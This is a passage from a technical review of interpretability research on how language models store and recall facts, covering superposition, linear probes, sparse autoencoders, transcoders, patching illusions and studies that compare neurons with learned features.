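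This argument explains why an interpretable mechanism might not exist, but it doesn't prove that none does. A network could memorize with one neuron per athlete, which would be easy to interpret, and the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B come closer to that arrangement. The team also acknowledges that a name can be a clue to a person's sport, so the task isn't pure memorization. With only 1,500 facts and 50,000 neurons, many different descriptions could fit the data.

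### Changes during training

It is hard to tell from a finished model whether a component has always had its present role. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo-7B at 40 points during training and again at the end, using 160 facts from ten relations. For each predicted token, they worked backwards from the output and kept the attention heads and feed-forward layers whose contributions passed a threshold. They called a component general if it contributed across the whole sentence, and more specialized if it contributed only to answers for one relation or one fact.

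During training, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads specialized in one relation increased from 8 to 78, and those specialized in individual answers from 11 to 99. General heads usually kept their role from one snapshot to the next, while answer-specific heads did so only 48% of the time. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about locations after about 104 billion tokens of training, and on names of people after about 293 billion.

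Hakimi and colleagues emphasize that the answer-specific heads were unstable even late in training. The heads in the last intermediate snapshot had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the final model, where 1 would mean identical sets. But that snapshot came after 838 billion tokens and the final model after 2.7 trillion, so more than two-thirds of the training took place between them.

All 32 feed-forward layers contributed throughout, mostly in general roles. Once accuracy passed about 80%, many became specific to a relation, but these usually returned to a general role later. The researchers suggest that feed-forward layers provide steady processing while attention heads adapt. They advise caution because they used a threshold of 0.9 for feed-forward layers and 0.1 for heads. They also treated each feed-forward layer as one unit, so a layer could look stable even if thousands of its neurons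 changed roles.

### Recall and reasoning

A model may use a fact as a step in its reasoning instead of giving it as the answer. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tested whether recall and reasoning depend on different parts of a model. They identified components that responded differently to 30 recall prompts than to 30 reasoning prompts, then disabled those components.

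| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with recall | −15% | −2% |
| Associated with reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random | −2% | −2% |

The pattern suggests that the two tasks depend partly on different components, but a 15% drop on 30 prompts is only four or five answers. The paper attributes recall to early and middle layers and reasoning to deeper ones, in three model families. Yet its experimental setup describes only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the layers most consistently associated with reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those associated with recall included 17, 19 and 25.

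A difference between the two sets of prompts could also reflect whether the information comes from the weights or from the text, rather than whether the model is recalling or reasoning. One prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The model can answer from the prompt without recalling anything.

In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues examined reasoning tasks that require stored facts. They found that models sometimes took shortcuts instead of recalling the facts they needed, and that strengthening recall improved the models' reasoning. A model can therefore have a fact in its weights and be able to extract it, but fail to do so when a question requires it.

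## Finding feature directions with probes and sparse dictionaries

Many neurons, like the baseball neuron in Pythia, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron's activation alone doesn't reveal which of these the text contains. Many researchers therefore look instead for directions, which can combine many neurons, and hope that each direction stands for a single feature.

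### Superposition in a plane

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions for the features. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If a layer uses more directions than it has neurons, they can't all line up with individual neurons, so each neuron will respond to several features.

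To test whether training produces such an arrangement, they built a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared errors $(x_i-x_i')^2$, each multiplied by the importance of its feature.

Consider three equally important features in a plane. The best way to fit all three is to point them 120 degrees apart, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. With $b=0$, the network recovers the following:

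| Actual strengths | Before ReLU | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature comes back perfectly because ReLU removes the negative values that it causes elsewhere. When two are active, they interfere, so both may come back too weak or the weaker one may disappear. When all three are equally active, they cancel out.

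Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how often features occur together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active only 0.7% of the time. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third, which is then lost the 5% of the time it occurs. Elhage and colleagues also measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length 1, the fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the squared dot products between the feature's direction and every direction in the set, including itself. In the triangle, each feature gets $1/(1+0.25+0.25)$, or two-thirds of a dimension.

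Training produced arrangements of this kind. The network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions, and it kept only the two most important when all features were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The same network without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

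These results show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far they extend to real networks. Superposition may also not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but must assign equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss even without superposition. Some features may also need more than one direction, since *Towards a mathematical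 theory of superposition* (2026) notes that interpretable features sometimes have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest way to find a direction is to start with the concept. To look for "located in Seattle", a researcher could collect activations at the last token of many landmarks' names and label each landmark as in Seattle or elsewhere. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these vectors. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as

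$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

and training adjusts the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit the labels. Difference of means needs no training. It subtracts the average vector of the negative examples from the average vector of the positive ones:

$$v=\bar x_{\text{Seattle}}-\bar x_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

A difference of means and a probe can give different directions. Suppose the activation is $(1+n,\,n)$ for landmarks in Seattle and $(n,\,n)$ for others, where $n$ is an unrelated quantity with the same average in both groups. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is what the model adds for Seattle. But projecting an activation onto it gives $1+n$ or $n$, which are hard to tell apart if $n$ varies widely. A probe can learn the direction (1, −1), which gives exactly 1 or 0. This direction detects Seattle better, but it isn't the one the model writes, and adding it to an activation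 would also lower the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with Seattle.

The weakness of difference of means is that the direction includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the landmarks in the comparison set are mostly European, the direction will partly represent the United States.

Sparse probing allows only $k$ nonzero entries in $w$, so the probe can use at most $k$ neurons. With $k=1$, it finds the neuron that best detects a concept, and raising $k$ shows how many neurons a good detector needs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probing to test more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features were readable only from combinations of polysemantic neurons. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to features of the general context, such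 as whether a text was in French.

A neuron can detect a concept accurately without being dedicated to it, because other text may activate it more strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for neurons that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. The neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, so a text with the phrase almost always scored higher than one without it. Yet the text that activated each neuron most contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases.

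Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and check whether the output changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the concepts that researchers think to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead searches for a whole set of directions, called a dictionary, without labels. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

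$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1. Training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Sparsity makes the problem solvable because many combinations of a long list of features can produce the same short vector, but usually few of those combinations have only a handful of active features.

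Their language model had one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded so specifically to Arabic script. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons had a sizeable weight in the feature's direction.

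To find out whether the typical feature was also interpretable, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation, because a polysemantic neuron can look consistent in its strongest examples alone. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable and 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. These scores depend on one person's judgement of 162 features and neurons. The researchers had also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active.

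An SAE could find patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the model's weights and training another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. It still found features for single words, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They also set the Arabic feature to zero while the original model was running, which made it worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they fixed features at high values, the model generated text that matched their interpretations of those features. The SAE's training objective doesn't include the model's output, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses these directions.

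### Errors, splitting and absorption

The rebuilt activations are never exact. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's version, the model's loss rose by 21% of the increase that removing the layer would have caused. With 131,072 features and a weaker penalty, this fell to 5.5%. They warn that such percentages can mislead, because a long tail of rare features may account for the remaining loss increase. Many facts are likely to be in that tail. A feature that matters only for the Space Needle would barely affect the average loss, so an SAE could omit it and still score well. When Arora and colleagues looked for circuits of SAE features, they allowed the unexplained error to be part of the circuit.

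The penalty also makes active features too weak. If a single feature has a true strength of $a$, the SAE's estimate $f$ minimizes $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives $f=a-\lambda/2$. With $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the estimate is 0.9.

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. For the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one responded mostly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. The finer features describe real distinctions, and nobody had thought to look for the one that responds to encoded text. But if the number of features keeps growing with the dictionary, it makes little sense to ask how many the model has, or whether a fact has its own feature.

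In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Suppose the model represents "landmark" and "Space Needle" as perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. If the SAE uses a feature for each, the L1 penalty counts 2. A single feature that points halfway between them can represent both with a strength of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The SAE therefore reduces the penalty by building "landmark" into its Space Needle feature. Its "landmark" feature may then activate for the Eiffel Tower and every other landmark, but not for the Space Needle. Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *A is for Absorption* using features for the first letter of a word. A feature that seems to detect words beginning with S can fail on particular words for no apparent reason. An inactive general feature at "le" therefore doesn't show that the model fails to represent the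 concept there.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model but not how a layer computes them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained transcoders to imitate the feed-forward layer itself. A transcoder receives the layer's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$z(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

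Training minimizes

$$\|\mathrm{FF}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i(x)$$

where $\mathrm{FF}(x)$ is the real layer's output. A transcoder has the same form as a plain feed-forward layer, with many more hidden units, of which only a few are active at a time. Like a neuron, each of its features has a vector that reads from the residual stream and a vector that writes to it.

This makes it easy to calculate how one feature affects another in a later layer at the same token. If feature $i$ has strength $z_i$ and writing vector $d_i$, and the later feature $j$ has reading vector $e_j$, the direct contribution is

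$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed after training, so it describes a connection that holds for every prompt. In contrast, the strength of the connection between SAE features before and after a real feed-forward layer changes with the input, because each feature spreads over many neurons with their own nonlinearities.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much these connections reveal by trying to explain features of GPT-2 small without reading text that activated them. One feature in the ninth layer received input from earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it detected semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the examples that activated it most confirmed this. They also examined prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should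 continue with a later year. Some transcoder features responded to years in a certain range and promoted the years that followed.

In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. The difference is too small to favour either method, but it suggests that imitating the layer's computation doesn't make features harder to interpret.

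A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs while computing them differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the real layer and of the transcoder. The two agreed well only for features that closely matched a single neuron, and other features also varied more between training runs. About 9,800 features in dictionaries of 32,000 had a close match in a second run, compared with only about 22,000 in dictionaries of 1 million. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect how the transcoder was trained rather than something in the language model. This weakens any claim that a particular transcoder feature is where a model stores a fact.

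### Groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build directions from neurons that tend to be active together. They collect the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, written as a weighted group of neurons. The matching row of $Y$ gives its strength on every token. The algorithm, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, minimizes the squared difference between $A$ and $ZY$. The strengths in $Y$ can't be negative, so the method can only reconstruct each activation by adding features. To keep the groups small, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each column of $Z$ to zero. Multiplying a column by $W_{\text{out}}$ gives the vector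 that the feature adds to the residual stream.

The days of the week show how such groups can share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues separated the neurons common to all seven weekday features from those exclusive to one day. They then amplified each set after the prompt "I think that" and measured the change in the logits:

| Amplified neurons | Effect on their own day | Effect on the other six days |
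|---|---|---|
| Common to all days | +4.7 to +6.0 | the same |
| Exclusive to Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Exclusive to Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |

The shared neurons promote weekdays in general, and the exclusive ones select a particular day. For Tuesday, they do this almost entirely by suppressing the other days. A single neuron can therefore be useful to all seven weekday features. Shafran and colleagues suggest that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect this sharing, and not only be a side effect of how SAEs are trained.

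They also compared methods by steering Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. A language model scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The neuron groups did better than published SAEs at every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference of means. Part of this success was expected in the upper layers, because there, for all the unsupervised methods, they derived a feature's concept from the tokens its direction promotes and then tested whether adding the direction produced text about that concept. They also extracted at most 400 features per layer, far fewer than a large SAE has. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes large-scale comparisons of this method with SAEs as limited.

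### When labels are available

When researchers already know which concept they want, an SAE often does worse than a simpler method. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite an experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who used SAE features as inputs to classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks. These classifiers did not outperform logistic regression on the model's activations.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering in Gemma 2 models. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, and SAEs weren't competitive. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the model's activations or weights.

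The supervised methods had an advantage because they received labeled examples of each concept, while an SAE has to find its features without any. An SAE feature can also fail because its label describes it badly. But anyone who wants to find where a model represents a landmark's city has labeled examples, so the comparison is fair for that purpose. A stronger argument for sparse dictionaries is that they can reveal features nobody was looking for, like the one for base64-encoded text.

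### Dormant pathways

A causal test changes the activation along a direction $v$, which has length 1 here. The three usual interventions are:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Steering | $x+\alpha v$ |
| Ablation | $x-(v\cdot x)\,v$ |
| Patching from another prompt's activation $x'$ | $x+(v\cdot x'-v\cdot x)\,v$ |

Ablation tests whether the model relies on the direction. Steering tests what the direction can cause, but a large $\alpha$ can push the activation far outside its normal range. Patching seems safer because it only sets the activation along the direction to its value on another prompt.

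Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching can also mislead. This can happen even in a network with three hidden units. Suppose the units are $(t,\,0,\,t)$ for the input $t$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output is then $t$, and it depends entirely on the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, but it would affect the output if it were not.

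Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The third unit, which carries the input to the output, hasn't changed, so the result wrongly suggests that the patched direction carries it. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the second unit, which was 0. Patching either the first or the second unit alone doesn't change the output.

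The same can happen with facts. Any layer that carries information about a landmark may contain one direction that varies with the landmark but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but normally stays constant. Intervening on a direction that combines the two could change the answer from "Seattle" to "Paris" at a layer that plays no part in retrieving the city. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in experiments on factual recall and connected them to rank-one edits like ROME. This is a possible explanation for why edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little effect, as Hase and colleagues observed.

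To check for this, Makelov and colleagues propose removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patching again. In the example, this leaves only the second unit, and the effect disappears. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition behind this check is too broad. By that definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, so a failed check doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated in those experiments.

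The reply gives good reason not to treat the check as decisive, but the underlying problem remains. In the three-unit network, patching produces exactly the same output as it would if the direction really carried the input. To tell the cases apart, researchers need other evidence, such as whether the parts of the direction also vary and affect the answer in ordinary runs. The risk is greatest when they search for the direction that changes the output most, since that search can select a dormant pathway as easily as a real one. Difference of means and SAEs don't optimize for the output, so they are less likely to find a dormant pathway by accident.

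### Features for the year in a question

The answer to some factual questions depends on the date, as in "In 2020, who was the president?" In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) looked for transcoder features that handle the date in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B. They chose questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024. Of the features at the year's tokens, they kept those that most influenced the answer.

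In Gemma, 31 features were influential for every year. They were concentrated in layers 4 to 7 and responded to general patterns, such as four-digit numbers that represent years. About 40 others recurred for each particular year. Some of these had a meaning beyond the number, such as one in layer 7 that responded to text about the coronavirus pandemic and several in layer 14 that responded to people, places and events from a certain period.

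The researchers then suppressed the 31 general features and scored the answers by how many words they shared with the expected ones. These are the scores for 2020, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Question with the year, unchanged model | 0.908 |
| Question with the year, 31 random features suppressed | 0.736 |
| Question with the year, 31 general time features suppressed | 0.381 |
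| Question about the present, without a year | 0.514 |

The time features clearly matter more than random ones. But suppressing them did more than make the model ignore the year, which should have lowered the score only to about 0.514. The score fell further because the model also became more likely to give answers that fitted neither wording. The intervention was stronger than ablation, which may explain part of the damage. It replaced each strength $n$ with $-2(1+n)$, so a feature with a strength of 3 went to −8, although ReLU features are never negative in normal use. Random features are also a weak control unless they are about as active as the time features at the year's tokens.

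Steering was less successful. Govindan and colleagues amplified the features for 2020 to make Gemma answer a question about the present as if it were about that year. The score rose from 0.071 to 0.177, a little over a third of the way to the 0.351 that the model reached when the question named the year. For 2024, it rose only from 0.081 to 0.093. They suggest that the model was still responding to the question's original wording, which was about the present, and that amplifying the features at almost every token may have disrupted its processing. They also left attention unchanged, although attention has to carry the date to where the model uses it.

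Results for Qwen3-4B are harder to interpret. Suppressing its general time features weakened its preference for the dated answer without reversing it. Unlike in the other two models, it also made the model considerably worse at unrelated reasoning questions. The transcoders captured less of Qwen's computation, with a score of 0.46 compared with 0.73 for Gemma, so the features may describe Qwen less well.

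The search covered only the year's tokens, so it found how these models represent the year, which is only part of the question. A feature for 2020 can help select the right president without containing the president's name, much as the relation heads in Pythia promote countries without favouring the right one.

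## Whether learned features improve on neurons

A sparse dictionary is a second network that only approximates the original model, so it has to offer something the model's own neurons don't. Researchers usually argue that its features are easier to explain. Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons using manual ratings. Later comparisons cover far more units because language models write and test the explanations.

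### Scores from automatic explanations

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a version of this test that needs little compute. An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, is given 40 short excerpts in which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description of the feature. A scorer model then classifies new excerpts using only that description. In detection, it predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and it predicts whether the marks are in the right places. The feature is active in half of the excerpts, so guessing scores about 0.5.

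A description can score well on fuzzing if it covers the right tokens, but it must cover the right contexts to score well on detection. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a description about verbs that link a subject to further information. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the active token was usually "is", but only 0.43 on detection because such verbs occur in almost any text.

The active excerpts came in equal numbers from each tenth of the feature's activation range, from the weakest to the strongest. A unit therefore scores well only if it means much the same thing throughout its range. These are the median scores:

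| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE features (residual stream) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE features (feed-forward output) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

By this test, Llama's neurons were no easier to explain than the features of an untrained SAE. Fuzzing scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.69).

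Both scores measure what activates a unit and leave out its effect on the model's output. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because no simple description covered the texts that activated it. A neuron that promotes "Seattle" in many unrelated contexts could score badly for the same reason.

Transcoders did better than SAEs. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both on Pythia-160M, with 32 of 32,768 features active at a time. Fuzzing accuracy was 85.4% for the transcoder and 74.6% for the SAE, and the transcoder's explanations lost less accuracy on weak activations. The researchers also added a skip connection, a matrix that passes the layer's input straight to the transcoder's output. In Gemma 2 2B, this version scored 84.6% on fuzzing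 and the SAE scored 80.5%. Inserting it into the model raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE. The researchers recommended using transcoders instead of training SAEs on feed-forward outputs.

### Neurons on a benchmark for SAEs

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated each neuron as if it were an SAE feature, with its activation as the strength and its writing weights as the direction. They then ran SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs, on five models. They also tested a version that kept only the ten most active neurons per token, and the neurons of a model with random weights. These are some of the scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

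| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
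| Changing one attribute of an entity | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | not tested |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over neurons. The table supports this, but partly because several of the tests distinguish poorly between good and bad features. On sparse probing, the random model scored higher than the top ten neurons of the trained one. A unit can score well on this test if its activation correlates with a label, regardless of what else activates it. Neurons also avoid absorption, a fault that sparse training introduces, but the random model had almost none either, so a low absorption score doesn't show that neurons represent anything well.

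Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closed most of the gap in explanation scores between neurons and SAE features in both Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the scores were 0.751 for all neurons, 0.807 for the top ten and 0.817 for the SAE. But those ten neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the Gemma layer's output and 24% in the Llama layer's.

These scores aren't comparable with those of Paulo and colleagues, who found a much larger gap. In the SAEBench version, as Ye and colleagues describe it, only two of 14 texts are active, so a scorer that called every text inactive would be right 86% of the time. The studies also used different scoring models and kept different numbers of neurons. Any of these differences could explain why the gaps differ.

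The last row of the table, RAVEL, is the test most directly related to facts. It changes features to alter one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without altering others, such as its continent. No method changed the intended attribute in more than about 1% of cases. All of them left the other attributes unchanged at least 94% of the time, but this is expected when edits rarely have any effect. The SAE's lead in removing spurious correlations is uncertain because the score varies widely with the number of features that researchers ablate.

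One of the researchers also read the ten strongest examples for 50 units of each kind, without knowing which kind they came from. The researcher could interpret 14 neurons, 18 units from the top-ten version, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word. Because the researcher saw only strong activations, this comparison leaves out the part of the activation range where neurons do worst.

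Despite their similar scores, the methods hadn't found the same things. Of the transcoder's 16,384 features, 66% had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron's writing vector, and only 3.2% had one above 0.9. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated concepts that the neurons mix together or produced features that the layer doesn't use.

### Splitting a gated neuron by sign

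In 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this question in more detail, although Shabalin had helped write the earlier recommendation to switch to transcoders. They first had to decide what counts as one unit in a gated layer. Let $g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u=w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ be a neuron's two readings of the input. Its activation is $a=\sigma(g)\,u$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so

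$$a\approx gu=\tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\big]$$

The first square depends on $x$ only through the vector $w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{in}}$, and the second only through $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{in}}$. Inputs along the sum make the activation strongly positive, and inputs along the difference strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two vectors the neuron's effective encoders and derive them from the gradient of the activation. They found that the strong activations of 300 neurons in Gemma 3 4B roughly followed these vectors.

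Suppose $w_{\text{gate}}=(1,0)$ and $w_{\text{in}}=(0,1)$, and $\sigma$ is the Swish function. These four inputs all have the same length, apart from rounding:

| Input $x$ | $g$ | $u$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| (4.2, 0) | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 0.4 |

The neuron responds to neither reading vector alone, and a negative $g$ nearly shuts it off. In the first row it adds 8.6 times its writing vector to the stream, and in the second it subtracts the same amount. In the models that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the two reading vectors are nearly perpendicular, and so are the two effective encoders. The inputs that make a neuron positive may therefore have nothing in common with those that make it negative. A study that pools both sets of inputs could make the neuron look polysemantic even if each sign had a single meaning.

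One method counts each neuron as two features with opposite writing vectors, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 features. For each token, it keeps only the strongest activations, usually 32 to 128, and sets the rest to zero. The pruned layer then works like a narrow transcoder but needs no training.

### Transcoder features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these signed neurons with transcoder features and found that many of the features were near-copies of neurons. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading vector has a high cosine similarity with one of a neuron's effective encoders and its writing vector has a high similarity with the same neuron's writing vector. In most transcoders, these features formed a distinct cluster that can be separated with a similarity threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. A neuron's activation also predicted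 whether its neuron feature was active, with a median AUC of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

They searched 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These are the results for Gemma 3, using transcoders with about 262,000 features per layer:

| Model | Share of features, one late layer | Share of activations, same layer | Share of activations, second half of the model |
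|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The first two columns of percentages use a threshold of 0.6 and a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. Neuron features are a minority of the features, but they account for most of the activations because they are active more than ten times as often as the others.

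The rise from 57.9% to 82.8% suggests that neurons matter more in larger models, but the share in the last column, which uses a threshold of 0.7 and averages over all the later layers, stays near half. The share of features grows partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the transcoder stays equally wide.

In the first half of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for only 12% to 27% of activations. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Qwen3-1.7B, where the share was 26% in the first half and 14% in the second.

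Neuron features also appear in a known mechanism for addition. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and zeroing those neurons lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder for that layer that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

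They regard the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training. But accuracy fell much further when they removed all 87 than when they removed only the other 63, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone. The 24 may be backups of the kind that makes single ablations misleading.

### Reconstruction and replacement

A sparse version of a layer can succeed in two ways. It can reproduce the layer's output, which is reconstruction, or it can leave the model's predictions unchanged when it runs in place of the layer, which is replacement. Dunefsky and colleagues measured the second by inserting a transcoder and recording the model's loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained,

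$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\sum\|y-\bar y\|^2}$$

where $y$ is the layer's output, $\hat y$ the sparse version's output and $\bar y$ the average output. They measure replacement by the KL divergence between the original probabilities $P$ of the next token and the new ones $\hat P$:

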